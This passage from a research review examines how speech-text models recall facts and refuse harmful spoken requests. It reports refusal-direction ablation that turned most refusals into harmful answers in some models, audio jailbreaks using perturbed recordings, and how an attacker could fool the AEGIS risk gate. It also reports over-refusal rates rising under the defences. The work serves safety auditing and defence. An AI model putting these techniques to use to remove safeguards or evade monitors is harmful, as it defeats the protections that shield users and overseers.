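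The weak trace in speech mostly reflects how rarely SpiritLM recalls the fact from speech at all. *Locating and interpreting factual association in Speech Language Models* (Modica and Landin, 2025), the master's thesis behind the paper, reports that SpiritLM correctly completed 73.9 per cent of the written statements but only 11.0 per cent of the spoken ones. The right answer had an average probability of 37.8 per cent in writing and 1.8 per cent in speech, and corrupting the name cannot remove more probability than the answer had to begin with. On 754 statements that SpiritLM could complete from text, corruption lowered the answer's probability by 49 percentage points for written prompts and 1.9 for spoken ones.

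A fairer test uses the 70 statements that the model did complete from speech. On these, corruption removed 16.9 points and the trace was somewhat less diffuse, still peaking around the end of the name. The effect of restoring each component was still small, perhaps partly because spoken prompts are longer. They averaged 63 tokens, compared with 10 for written prompts, and the researchers restored one token at a time, which leaves most of a spoken name corrupted.

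The recordings are another weakness. When Modica and Landin transcribed the spoken prompts with a small version of Whisper, the word error rate was 19 per cent, though some of the errors may come from Whisper rather than the recordings. They consider this rate good for prompts full of proper nouns, but the experiment depends on those names, and the model is unlikely to recall the right fact from a garbled one. The study also covers only one model and one synthetic dataset. The researchers leave open whether the added noise, imperfect alignment or the speech tokens explain the weak effect.

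Speech produced much clearer effects in Qwen2-Audio, which takes in continuous vectors. Chung, Dong and colleagues (*Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models*, 2026) kept only the 350 spoken statements that the model completed correctly. They found strong effects in the late layers of the audio encoder and in feed-forward components in the middle of the backbone, where Meng and colleagues had also found them for text. Successful recall from speech may well use the same machinery as recall from text.

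Chung and colleagues conclude that the audio encoder holds some of the factual knowledge, but this seems doubtful because the late encoder layers carry the spoken name to the backbone. Restoring those layers would therefore help even if the encoder contained no facts.

### When the words arrive but the answer doesn't

Sternberg's and Modica's groups tested different models, so their work doesn't show whether SpiritLM had readable words for the facts it failed to recall. In *Repairing Speech Access After Text Updates with Frozen Affine Fields*, Hsu, Wang and colleagues (2026) made both kinds of measurement on one model, Qwen2.5-Omni, which they trained on 14,267 facts written as questions and answers. It then answered 91.9 per cent of the questions correctly when they were typed and 15.2 per cent when they were spoken. Yet the activation at the end of a spoken question was enough to pick out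 the matching typed question from 600 candidates 50.3 per cent of the time, compared with 0.17 per cent by chance.

In a steering experiment on a smaller set of facts, adding the same learned vector for every question raised accuracy on spoken questions from 21.9 to 60.2 per cent. The researchers had fitted the vector on other questions, and a single fixed vector cannot supply the individual answers. This suggests that the model already had the facts and enough information about each question to retrieve them.

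But the typed questions used a plain question-and-answer format, while the spoken ones used the model's standard audio format. Some of the gap may come from this difference, which would also explain why a single vector closes so much of it. Putting typed questions into the audio format would show how much of the gap comes from the format rather than from speech.

In *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026) traced a similar failure to the last layers. In Qwen2.5-Omni and another open model, MiniCPM-o, the activations for a spoken question and its written version became similar in the middle layers. The models' preference for the right answer then diverged between speech and text in the late layers (23 to 28 in Qwen2.5-Omni). On a set of reasoning tasks, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 72.7 per cent from text and 59.9 per cent from speech. Qwen2-Audio had no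 clear stage where speech and text activations became similar, so its failures may begin earlier.

### Reading the silent transcript in an audit

If a model passes the check on known recordings, an auditor can use tools designed for text to see roughly how the model interpreted a spoken request. A wrong word in the middle layers would suggest that a harmless reply came from mishearing the request.

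The recovery rates overstate how well this would work in an audit, because the researchers already knew which word to look for. An auditor without a transcript would have to choose among many candidates. Billa tried something close to this with Ultravox, decoding the last layer with the logit lens and giving the resulting text to a separate copy of the backbone. The copy classified 88.1 per cent of news stories correctly, against 86.7 per cent for Ultravox itself. On film reviews it scored 51.3 per cent, about chance, while Ultravox scored 84.2. Billa attributes this to the decoded text easily losing negations and intensifiers. Losing a "not" can also make a harmless request read as a dangerous one, so an auditor who can tell the topic from the decoded text may still be unable to judge whether the request is harmful.

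Even a perfect word-level reading would be the same whether a child or an adult asked how to use a power drill. The phonetic units in the basic version of SpiritLM mainly capture which sounds the speaker makes, and Nguyen and colleagues added pitch and style units in a second version to make it expressive. According to *Benchmarking Prosody Encoding in Discrete Speech Tokens* (2025), researchers have mostly judged speech tokens by their linguistic content and treated other variation as something to remove. The model may still represent an angry voice or a barking dog when the lens shows no sign of it, so auditors need separate probes for tone, speaker and background sound.

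Auditors also need to repeat causal tests on speech, even where the words are readable. A mechanism that works on typed requests, such as a refusal direction, may respond weakly or not at all to spoken ones. The SpiritLM figures are a reason to report these tests separately for requests the model handled correctly, since an average over all requests can mostly reflect how often the model failed.

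## Refusal of spoken requests in five models

A speech-text model's refusal of a dangerous spoken request may depend on something in the audio interface's output, or on what the text backbone learned from typed requests. An auditor who knows which can examine the right part of the model. In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, Foo and Lee looked for a direction that separates harmful from harmless spoken requests, removed it at one place in the model at a time, and measured how much the tendency to refuse fell.

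### The refusal direction in text models

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, a study of 13 open chat models. For each model, they took the difference between its average activations for 128 harmful instructions and for 128 harmless ones. Removing the resulting direction from every layer largely stopped the models from refusing harmful instructions, while adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

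Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that the direction's meaning was unclear. It might represent refusal, harm or danger, or something with no simple name. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues later found several independent directions that control refusal in text models (*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, 2025). Joad, Hawasly and colleagues compared 11 kinds of refusal, such as declining a dangerous request and declining one that lacks necessary information (*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, 2026). Their directions differed considerably, but steering along any of them increased refusals in much the same way. A direction that controls refusal may therefore be only part of the mechanism.

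### Spoken requests and their harmless partners

Foo and Lee took 588 harmful requests from three text benchmarks, covering 14 categories of harm, and converted them to speech with one synthetic voice. They paired each with a harmless request on the same subject. For example, they might pair a request to write malware with a question about how security teams contain it. Without this pairing, the direction might separate requests by subject instead of by harmfulness. But the harmless requests came from templates and the harmful ones were natural commands, so the two groups also differ in phrasing.

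The researchers fitted the direction on ten categories and tested it on the other four, which contained 238 pairs about drugs, cyberattacks, biological and chemical harm, and fraud. A direction that detected only the training topics would fail this test. They also held out one category at a time, skipping drugs because it had only four pairs.

The researchers' main model was Qwen2.5-Omni, whose backbone has 28 layers. Audio Flamingo 3 uses the same backbone with a different audio encoder and interface. Voxtral has a Ministral backbone, and Ultravox and DeSTA2.5 both use Llama 3.1, so the five models cover three backbone families. DeSTA2.5 also receives a written transcript from a speech recogniser, which makes it partly a pipeline. They dropped a sixth model, LLaMA-Omni, because it refused almost nothing.

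### Measuring refusal from the first word

Chat models usually begin refusals with a few stock phrases, such as "I'm sorry", and begin helpful answers with words such as "Sure" or "Here". Foo and Lee fixed a list of opening tokens for each kind of reply before they changed anything in the models. They then defined the refusal margin G:

G = log Σ(refusal openers) e^z − log Σ(compliance openers) e^z

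Here z is a token's logit for the first position of the reply. The margin G is also the logarithm of the refusal openers' total probability divided by that of the compliance openers, so the two groups are equally likely at G = 0. Before any intervention, Qwen2.5-Omni had an average margin of 6.85 on the held-out harmful requests. A margin of that size makes the refusal openers about 940 times as likely as the compliance openers.

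The refusal list includes "I", which could also begin a compliant answer such as "I can help with that". But in the saved Qwen2.5-Omni replies, all 300 refusals began with "I'm", and none of the 180 compliant answers began with "I".

### Removing a direction

For each backbone layer, Foo and Lee computed a direction r from two averages:

r = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

Each μ is the average activation at the last position of the prompt. The double bars denote the length of a vector, so r has length 1. Removing r from an activation x takes two steps:

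x⊥ = x − (x · r) r

x′ = (‖x‖ / ‖x⊥‖) x⊥

The first step subtracts the part of x that lies along r. The second scales the result back to x's original length, so that later layers do not receive an unusually short vector. Suppose x is (3, 4) and r is (1, 0). The part along r is 3, so the first step gives (0, 4). The length has dropped from 5 to 4, so the second step multiplies by 5/4 and gives (0, 5).

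Foo and Lee removed the direction at every position in the sequence, but at only one layer in each run. Arditi and colleagues had removed theirs from all layers at once, which shows that refusal depends on the direction but not the depth at which it does. For the audio interface, which has no last prompt position, Foo and Lee averaged the vectors over each recording before computing the direction. As a control, they removed random directions at every site.

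### Backbone and audio interface compared

In Qwen2.5-Omni, removal had a large effect in the middle and later layers of the backbone and almost none at the audio interface.

| Where the researchers removed the direction | Change in refusal margin |
|---|---|
| Audio interface, one direction | −0.013 |
| Audio interface, 16 directions together | −0.14 |
| Layer 8 | −0.10 |
| Layer 14 | −2.51 |
| Layer 16 | −7.10 |
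| Layer 17 | −9.19 |
| Layer 20 | −5.43 |

*Qwen2.5-Omni, harmful requests from the four held-out categories.*

Removing the layer 16 direction lowered the average margin from 6.85 to −0.25, which made the two groups of openers almost equally likely. Random directions changed the margin by at most 0.02 at any site. The results were similar when the researchers held out one category at a time, with changes of −7.53 for layer 16 and −0.005 for the interface.

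The interface result would mean little if the model were ignoring the recording, so Foo and Lee tested this by replacing the audio encoder's output with zeros. This lowered the margin by 4.7 on 16 recordings. The model clearly uses the audio, as expected, since the recording contains the request. But the figure is a poor measure of how much the audio matters. If these recordings started near the average margin, the model would still favour refusal openers with the encoder's output zeroed, perhaps because "I didn't hear a question" also begins with "I".

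The interface probably carries little information about whether a request is harmful, because that depends on how the request's words combine, while each vector from the interface represents a short stretch of sound. When these vectors are averaged over a whole recording, a question about containing malware may look much like a request to write it. Foo and Lee measured decodability only in the backbone, so they do not establish whether the interface direction separates harmful from harmless requests. They also note that their test would miss a mechanism that is nonlinear or that depends on particular positions in the recording.

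They also tried removing a direction inside the encoder, which again had no effect on the margin. But only 2 to 3 per cent of the removed component would have survived the encoder's last processing steps anyway, so they rightly treat this result as uninformative.

The other models broadly followed the same pattern. Removal at the interface lowered the margin by 0.004 in Voxtral and 0.07 in DeSTA2.5, and raised it by 0.40 in Ultravox. Removal at layer 20 in Ultravox lowered the margin by 7.69.

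In DeSTA2.5, removing the refusal direction has the largest effect at layer 20. This fits the activation patching results of Chen and colleagues, in which information about the sound had mostly reached the text positions by about layer 15. However, the words of a request may reach those positions at different layers.

### A direction learned from typed requests

If spoken refusals rely on what the backbone learned from text, a direction computed from typed requests should also work on speech. Foo and Lee gave the same requests to Qwen2.5-Omni's backbone as text and computed a second direction at layer 16. Removing this text direction while the model processed speech had 99 per cent of the effect of removing the speech direction. Removing the speech direction while the model processed typed requests had 73 per cent of the effect of removing the text direction.

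The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.76, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict* (2026) reports higher values, from 0.89 to 0.97, between refusal directions for text and for other single types of input. *SARSteer* (2025), however, describes directions fitted on harmful and safe speech as unreliable. Transfer was weaker from speech to text, possibly because the speech direction also picks up properties of the recordings that are irrelevant to typed requests.

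This transfer is the best evidence in the study that spoken and written refusals share a mechanism. But every recording was a word-for-word reading of the typed request, so the shared wording might explain the result. The researchers therefore reworded 47 requests, keeping the intent but few of the original words, and fitted the direction on the remaining 541 pairs. Removing the direction had 75 per cent as much effect on the reworded requests as on the original recordings of the same 47.

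Rewording rules out a simple match between words, but Qwen2.5-Omni could still be transcribing speech internally, as Sternberg and colleagues found in interleaved models. If so, the refusal direction may respond only to the transcribed words. Foo and Lee list audio mechanisms that bypass a transcript among the main things still to test.

### Layer 8 and self-repair

An auditor who used only a probe could be badly misled at layer 8 of Qwen2.5-Omni. Foo and Lee scored 177 held-out pairs by how far each activation lay along the direction. The scores separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.997 at every backbone layer tested. But removing the direction at layer 8 lowered the margin by only 0.10, about one seventieth of the effect at layer 16. *AEGIS* (2026) describes a similar mismatch in successful audio jailbreaks, where signs of risk can still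 be decoded but the tendency to refuse does not rise.

The near-perfect AUROC may reflect phrasing as well as harm, because the harmless requests came from templates and these pairs came from the same categories as the training pairs. Removing the direction at layer 8 barely affects the margin, regardless of what it separates there.

The model may not use that direction at layer 8, or it may use it but recover from its loss. The words of the request are still present at the audio positions, and attention in later layers can bring them to the last position again. This recovery would not require any special response to the damage.

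A third possibility is self-repair, in which later parts of a network compensate for a part that researchers have removed. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed the output of one attention layer in a text model and found that a later attention layer contributed more to the answer.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) give a simple way to measure self-repair. Suppose an attention head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next word. Without compensation, removing the head should lower that logit by 0.5. If it falls by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up the other 0.3. They found that self-repair was incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Perhaps 30 per cent of it came from the normalisation step before the output, which rescales the whole activation.

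Self-repair could plausibly affect refusal too. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, 2025) reports refusal features in two text models that stayed inactive until the researchers suppressed earlier ones. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that neighbouring layers partly cancel each other even without intervention. This pattern appeared in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2. A layer cancelled less when the previous layer contributed less. If one layer normally adds 1 and the next subtracts 0.3, removing the first contribution might therefore lower the total by only 0.7.

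To test whether layers could compensate for one another, Foo and Lee removed the directions at layers 8 to 15 in the same run. The margin fell by 6.01, 85 per cent of the effect of layer 16 alone in that run. Self-repair would produce this result, because layers 9 to 15 could no longer restore what layer 8 had lost. But layer 15 has a large effect by itself, so it could account for most of the drop even if the earlier layers contributed nothing.

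The small effect at layer 8 is still unexplained. Removing only layers 8 to 13 would be a cleaner test, since the effect begins to rise at layer 14. A large drop would show that the model depends on those layers as a group, although not on any one of them. To distinguish self-repair from ordinary processing, the researchers would also need to measure whether later components changed their output in response to the removal.

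### What the direction represents

Some of the effect at layer 16 comes from how the requests were phrased. When Foo and Lee replaced the template questions with natural harmless requests and refitted the direction, the change in the margin shrank from −7.10 to −1.79, which is smaller in size than the 3.55 threshold they had used to mark layers with a strong effect. The refitted direction changed the margin by only −0.03 at layer 8, so the effect is still larger at layer 16, but its size there depends heavily on the choice of harmless requests.

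The new requests came from XSTest, an over-refusal benchmark whose harmless prompts can sound dangerous. If the model already leans towards refusing some of them, subtracting their average also removes part of the refusal signal. The fall from −7.10 to −1.79 may therefore overstate the role of phrasing.

A control for specificity was also ambiguous. The researchers fitted directions between two groups of harmless requests, which should not differ in harm. Across eight such splits, removing the direction changed the margin by 0.47 on average, much more than removing a random direction did. The largest change was 1.89, slightly greater in size than the −1.79 from removing the refitted refusal direction. The average change was far smaller than that, but the control makes the refusal result look less secure than the tiny effects of random directions would suggest.

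With two other synthetic voices, safe XSTest prompts produced changes of −2.86 and −2.93, about 40 per cent as large as those for the corresponding unsafe contrasts. Foo and Lee conclude from these checks that the direction is linked to refusal and is not a pure measure of harmfulness.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) supports that reading with evidence from three text models. Activations at the last token of the request grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, while those at the end of the prompt, after the formatting tokens that follow the request, grouped mainly by whether the model refused. Foo and Lee fitted their direction at the end of the prompt.

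Zhao and colleagues also asked the models whether harmless requests could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction shifted the answers towards "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction still produced "No". The refusal direction made the models sound as if they were declining, without changing whether they classified the request as harmful. An auditor who finds a similar refusal direction in a speech-text model therefore cannot assume that it represents harmfulness.

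All of Foo and Lee's recordings were synthetic. Three more voices gave the same contrast between layer 16 and the interface in Qwen2.5-Omni. In recordings of human speech, hesitation, background noise and emotion could all affect how clearly the backbone registers a request.

### Similar margins, different replies

In separate runs, the researchers let the models write replies of up to 512 tokens and used a classifier to judge whether each reply was harmful. The changes in behaviour differed more across models than the changes in the margin, which were fairly similar.

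| Model | Harmful requests refused before removal | Margin before removal | Change in margin | Refusals that became harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 100% | 6.85 | −7.10 | 75% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 68% | 2.97 | −4.22 | 24% |
| Voxtral | 60% | 4.08 | −5.56 | 49% |
| Ultravox | 83% | 13.12 | −7.69 | 10% |
| DeSTA2.5 | 87% | 8.18 | −6.03 | 0% |

The starting margin probably explains some of this. Subtracting the change from the starting margin leaves 5.43 for Ultravox and 2.15 for DeSTA2.5, so both should still favour refusal. The result is below zero for Qwen2.5-Omni and Voxtral. But Ultravox, which has more margin left than DeSTA2.5, gave some harmful answers, while DeSTA2.5 gave none. Foo and Lee warn that the starting margins and the changes come from separate runs, so this arithmetic is only a rough guide.

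The first token is also an imperfect guide to the rest of the reply. For 180 Qwen2.5-Omni replies, the researchers compared the sign of the margin with an AI judge's label for the full text. The two agreed 81 per cent of the time, and 97 per cent when the margin was above 3 or below −3. For the 60 replies written after removal, where the margins were mostly near zero, agreement was only 70 per cent, so the measure is least reliable for the replies that matter most to the experiment. A different judge labelled those 60 replies. Nobody has repeated the check on the other models.

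The evidence is also stronger for some models than for others. Foo and Lee decided before the experiment that a model should refuse at least 70 per cent of harmful requests and answer at least 80 per cent of harmless ones. Audio Flamingo 3 and Voxtral did not meet these thresholds. For Audio Flamingo 3, they also fitted and tested the direction on the same 41 refused requests, so its change in margin isn't comparable with those of the other models. The three models that passed use backbones from only two families, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1.

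### What the experiment localises

In these five models, the first-token refusal margin depends most on the directions tested in the middle and later layers of the backbone, and far less on those tested in the interface. The experiment does not show which layers compute the refusal, because removing a direction from a layer that only passes on an earlier result could lower the margin as much as removing it from the layer that computed that result. In Qwen2.5-Omni, removal at layer 26, just before the output, still has about half the maximum effect, though this layer seems more likely to pass on the result than to compute it.

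Foo and Lee advise auditors to intervene on activations rather than rely only on probes, and to examine the inherited text backbone as well as the audio interface. The results at layer 8 are a good reason to intervene, provided that auditors also read full replies. DeSTA2.5 would look vulnerable from the margin alone, but none of its refusals became harmful answers.

The advice about the backbone is useful for developers who add audio parts to a text model they have already audited. The transfer from text to speech suggests some of the earlier work on refusal will still apply. However, if the interface garbles a request, the backbone could fail to recognise it as one to refuse.

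## Harmful speech that a model detects but does not refuse

A speech-text model that answers a dangerous request may have missed the harm, or it may have detected the harm and answered anyway. In *AEGIS*, Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these cases apart in six open models using audio jailbreaks, which are recordings designed to get around a model's safety training. They concluded that the models had detected the harm but not acted on it.

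### Risk and refusal at each layer

Liao and colleagues took two measurements at every layer of the backbone. To measure risk decodability, they trained a linear probe on the activation at the last input position to separate harmful recordings that the model had answered unsafely from harmless recordings that it had answered safely. They scored the probe by AUROC on held-out recordings.

For refusal-token probability, they listed the tokens that begin common refusals and applied the logit lens while the model wrote its reply:

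R(l) = (1/T) Σ_t Σ_v p(v, l, t)

Here p(v, l, t) is the probability that layer l gives to refusal token v at step t, and T is the number of steps in the reply.

In Qwen2-Audio, risk became easier to decode in the middle and late layers, while refusal-token probability stayed near zero in every layer. The researchers call this the risk-to-refusal gap and report a similar pattern in Gemma 4 E4B, Phi-4-Multimodal, VITA-1.5, Ultravox and Voxtral Small.

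The low refusal scores are weak evidence for a gap between detecting harm and refusing. The researchers selected recordings that the model had answered, so the last layer was bound to favour openings other than refusals. In earlier layers, the logit lens is often too noisy for a low score to mean much. Averaging over the reply also lowers the score. A 50-token refusal scores only 0.02 if the probability of refusal tokens is 1 at the first position and 0 after that. A curve for harmful requests that the model did refuse would show how much of the gap is particular to jailbreaks. Without one, the evidence for the gap comes mostly from the probe.

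### Harm or the form of an attack

One strength of the probe is that it could not succeed just by detecting that a refusal was coming, because the model had answered the harmful recordings and presumably most of the harmless ones.

But the harmful and harmless recordings probably differ in more than harm. The attacks included disguised requests, several languages, altered audio and conversations between several speakers. The harmless recordings used to train the defence were plain synthetic readings of ordinary prompts. If the probe used similar recordings, it could score well by detecting a second speaker or an odd turn of phrase. The rise through the layers does not rule this out, because attention may need several layers to bring any information about the recording to the last position.

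Probes on text models have failed in this way. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to separate malicious prompts from ordinary ones in three model families. Accuracy was above 98 per cent on new prompts from the collections used for training. But in one of the worst cases, a probe on Qwen2.5 detected only 0.5 per cent of the harmful prompts in one new collection and 1.5 per cent in another.

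The researchers next replaced the dangerous content in harmful prompts but kept the sentence structure, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. A probe on Llama 3.1 classified only 20.6 per cent of these harmless prompts correctly, but 96.0 per cent after the researchers rephrased them. The probe had evidently learned how harmful prompts are usually worded.

When Wang, Wei and colleagues asked the models whether a prompt was safe, the models did much better than the probes, with accuracy between 96.5 and 100 per cent. A probe's poor performance therefore doesn't mean that the model cannot recognise harm. However, those figures come from ordinary collections of harmful and harmless prompts, not from the altered prompts that had misled the probes.

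A fair test for speech would put harmless requests into the same forms as the attacks, such as a conversation about baking between several speakers. If the probe still separated harmful from harmless recordings, the form of the attack could not explain the probe's success.

### Different attacks, different failures

A speech-text model could plausibly detect harmful speech without refusing it, because text models show a similar gap. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports that harm becomes decodable in the middle layers of a multilingual model, while the change that accompanies refusal is largest in the late layers. The harm and refusal directions are nearly orthogonal, with an absolute cosine similarity of at most 0.10. *HARC* (2026) finds that the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 3.1 diverge most in late layers, and suggests that some jailbreaks suppress refusal whether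 or not the harm signal is present.

But not every jailbreak leaves the harm signal in place. Zhao and colleagues built a classifier from the harmfulness direction in three text models and tested it on jailbreaks that had succeeded. It caught 91 to 100 per cent of those that added a string of optimised characters to the request, but only 42 to 75 per cent of those that used persuasion. Persuasion seems to have made the models treat some requests as harmless.

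Audio attacks may differ in the same way. Liao and colleagues tested a defence that first converts the recording to text with Whisper. On SACRED-Bench, a set of conversations between several speakers, this lowered Qwen2-Audio's rate of unsafe answers from 42.5 to 3.2 per cent. On JALMBench, which includes disguised and multilingual requests, it raised the rate from 16.7 to 31.1 per cent. The conversations apparently get past the model because they are delivered as sound, unless Whisper dropped the harmful parts. The JALMBench requests still work as text. A single pair of curves is therefore not enough to support one explanation for both failures.

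### A gate that switches on refusal

The AEGIS defence leaves the original model unchanged and adds two trained parts. A small network, called the risk gate, takes the activation at the last input position of one middle layer and produces a score g between 0 and 1. Safety adapters, which are pairs of small matrices and have nothing to do with the audio interface, then change the activations in later layers:

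h(l) ← h(l) + α · g · B(l)A(l)h(l)

A(l) and B(l) are the trained matrices, and α sets the strength of the change. For a given α, an input that scores 0.9 gets a change 1.5 times as large as one that scores 0.6. Inputs that score below a threshold get no change. For inputs above it, the system keeps increasing α until the reply meets a preset criterion for refusal.

Liao and colleagues trained the gate and the adapters together. The training rewarded suitable replies and correct risk scores, and it slightly penalized high scores to discourage unnecessary intervention.

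Averaged over the six models and three benchmarks, the defence reduced unsafe answers from 17.9 to 0.4 per cent. When the researchers left a benchmark out of training and tested on it, the average was 2.6 per cent. With JALMBench left out, Voxtral Small still answered 13.2 per cent of that benchmark's attacks unsafely, down from 22.8 per cent without the defence.

The defence also made the models refuse more harmless requests. On a spoken version of XSTest, over-refusal rose by an average of 6.3 percentage points. That is an increase of more than a third over the undefended average of about 17 per cent, though Liao and colleagues call it marginal. For Voxtral Small, over-refusal more than tripled, from 3.2 to 10.9 per cent.

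To find out what the gate contributes, they removed it from Qwen2-Audio and let the adapters act on every input.

| Version | AJailBench | JALMBench | SACRED-Bench | Change in over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 12.6 | 16.7 | 42.5 | none |
| Gate and late adapters | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 | +5.3 |
| Late adapters, no gate | 0.3 | 2.0 | 2.2 | +21.9 |
| Adapters in every layer | 0.3 | 0.0 | 2.0 | +22.1 |

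*Unsafe answers in per cent, with the tested benchmark left out of training. Over-refusal in percentage points.*

The adapters stop nearly all the attacks by themselves. The gate mainly keeps them from acting on harmless requests.

### What the defence proves about the model

Liao and colleagues say that AEGIS reconnects the risk information with refusal. Their evidence is that the probability of refusal tokens in the late layers rises sharply when the defence is on. But AEGIS increases its intervention until the model refuses, so this probability would rise whenever the gate fires, even if the gate were responding to something other than harm.

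The results without the gate weaken the argument further. If the adapters can produce refusals without the mid-layer score, their success is weak evidence about whether the original model failed to refuse because it lacked that signal. The gate and adapters are also new components trained on labelled examples, so they can use information that the original model carried but never used. Similarly, the direction at layer 8 of Qwen2.5-Omni separated harmful from harmless requests, but refusal barely changed when Foo and Lee removed it.

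The gate's results provide some evidence that the middle layers carry information about harm. The gate let through most of the XSTest prompts that the ungated adapters would have made the model refuse, even though those prompts contain alarming words. It also worked on benchmarks left out of training, so it had not just memorised one kind of attack.

Both results would also fit a gate that reacts to unusual recordings. The XSTest prompts were plain synthetic readings, like the harmless training data, while many of the attacks were not. On SACRED-Bench, Qwen2-Audio gave unsafe answers to 1.6 per cent of attacks when training included that benchmark and to none when it didn't. The difference is small, but it suggests that the gate can react to these conversations without being trained on examples of them. Harmless recordings with several speakers, or with background sounds like those in *AOR-Bench*,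 would test whether the gate reacts to unusual audio.

A more direct test would change the original model's activations along the probe's risk direction, without the gate or adapters. In one of the text models that Zhao and colleagues studied, adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests raised the refusal rate to as much as 94 per cent. If strengthening the risk direction during a spoken jailbreak restored refusal, the model would at least be able to act on that signal. If it had no effect, the probe might be measuring something irrelevant to refusal.

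### Repairing noise-sensitive neurons

In *SPIRIT*, Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues (2025) looked for the failure in individual neurons. They studied an attacker who has full access to a model and makes small changes to the audio of a spoken request so that the model will comply, while listeners can still understand the recording. These attacks succeeded 79.5 per cent of the time on Qwen2-Audio and 91.7 per cent on LLaMA-Omni. Neither model complied with the same requests in clean speech or with random noise added, and their text backbones did not comply with the transcripts.

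The researchers suspected that certain neurons were unusually sensitive to the changes. For each neuron in the feed-forward components, they measured the average difference between the clean and the attacked recording:

ΔA = (1/L) Σ_n |A(attacked, n) − A(clean, n)|

A is the neuron's value at position n, and L is the number of positions. They then selected the neurons in either the audio encoder or the backbone with the largest differences and tried three repairs. Activation patching replaced the neurons' values with those from a clean version of the recording. The second repair added a constant to the values, and the third set them to zero.

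| Repair in Qwen2-Audio | Attacks without a harmful answer | Usefulness, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | 6.77 |
| Noise removal on the recording | 99.2% | 6.28 |
| Patching, 5% of backbone neurons | 96.3% | 6.80 |
| Patching, 20% of backbone neurons | 99.1% | 6.83 |
| Zeroing, 5% of backbone neurons | 60.2% | 6.63 |
| Zeroing, 20% of backbone neurons | 90.4% | 5.64 |

Patching in the backbone had the best results, stopping nearly all the attacks with no loss of usefulness, but the researchers measured safety and usefulness in different set-ups. To measure safety, they copied activations from the original clean recording, which a real defender would not have. To measure usefulness, they copied them from a recording cleaned by noise-removal software. This practical version may well stop attacks too, since noise removal alone stops 99.2 per cent of them, but these figures do not show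 whether it does. It also takes about three times as much computation per reply.

The safety scores depend on matching stock phrases, so a garbled reply can count as a successful defence. Adding a constant to 0.1 per cent of the encoder's neurons apparently stopped 99.7 per cent of attacks. But this repair also raised the model's word error rate on clean speech from 2.6 to 86 per cent, which means it had largely lost the ability to understand speech. Foo and Lee dropped LLaMA-Omni because it refused almost nothing, yet it appears safe on clean speech here. The scoring may also explain this difference, since an evasive or off-topic reply neither refuses nor agrees.

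### Where the two accounts disagree

Liao and colleagues place the failure after the model has detected the harm, whereas Djanibekov and colleagues place it earlier, in neurons that the altered sound disrupts. They argue that restoring those neurons' clean values lets the model process the request normally, so that its existing safety training leads it to refuse.

The patching results support this less strongly than they seem to. The model already refuses the clean recording, so copying in enough activations from that recording should restore the refusal regardless of which part of the model the attack affects. Zeroing tests the role of the sensitive neurons more directly, and zeroing 5 per cent of them left about 40 per cent of attacks working. Choosing the most sensitive neurons worked faster than choosing at random, so sensitivity is at least a useful guide to where to intervene.

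Some evidence suggests that the attacks hide the harm itself. In the researchers' transcripts of the attacked recordings, Whisper often replaced the dangerous word with a harmless one. Qwen2-Audio also uses a Whisper encoder, so it might have failed to recognize the same words. However, several of its published replies address the dangerous subject, which would be unlikely if the word had been lost. In some cases both models gave the harmful answer and then added a refusal. They may have detected the danger too late, or only after it appeared in their own text.

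To settle the matter, an auditor could combine the two methods by measuring risk decodability on the clean and attacked versions of the same request, with harmless recordings altered in the same way as a control. If the risk signal survived the attack, the failure would lie between detection and refusal, as Liao and colleagues propose. If it disappeared, the attack would have damaged detection.

Neither group tested attackers who adapt to the defence. The attacker in the SPIRIT tests was informed only about the undefended model, and the researchers added the repairs afterwards. MBZUAI's *Your voice can jailbreak a speech model* (2025), an article from the SPIRIT researchers' university, nevertheless describes the defence as holding up under a demanding threat model with a fully informed attacker. Liao and colleagues say they did not cover adaptive attacks. An attacker who knew about their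 gate could look for recordings that both lower its score and get the model to answer. The gate is an obvious target because it depends on one activation from one layer.

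## Whether safety features learned from text work on speech

If speech and text rely on the same safety features, an audit of the text backbone covers much of the speech-text model; otherwise, speech needs its own audit. In Qwen2.5-Omni, Foo and Lee found that a refusal direction computed from typed requests worked almost as well on speech as one computed from speech. But in *SARSteer*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) report that steering with vectors computed from speech made most of the models they tested less safe. They conclude that safety steering has to start from text.

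### Steering with speech and with a written refusal

Lin and colleagues converted harmful written questions into synthetic speech and paired each with a harmless question in similar words. For example, they paired a question about making a fake bank statement with a question about obtaining an official one. A typed instruction to give detailed steps accompanied every recording. They used 100 pairs to compute steering vectors and 250 to test them.

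They tried two vectors computed from speech. One is the average activation for harmless recordings minus the average for harmful ones. The other is the average for harmful recordings the model refused minus the average for harmful recordings it answered. While the model wrote its reply, they added a small multiple of the vector to the activations in every layer.

Their own method, SARSteer, leaves the recordings alone and changes the typed text. The model processes each harmful recording twice, once with the usual instruction and once with "I cannot assist with that." added to it. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages:

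v = μ(recording, instruction + refusal sentence) − μ(recording, instruction)

The same recordings appear in both averages, so the difference between them is mostly the effect of the written sentence. The vector also reduced harmful answers when Lin and colleagues computed it from harmless recordings, though less reliably. It therefore seems to capture refusal in general more than danger.

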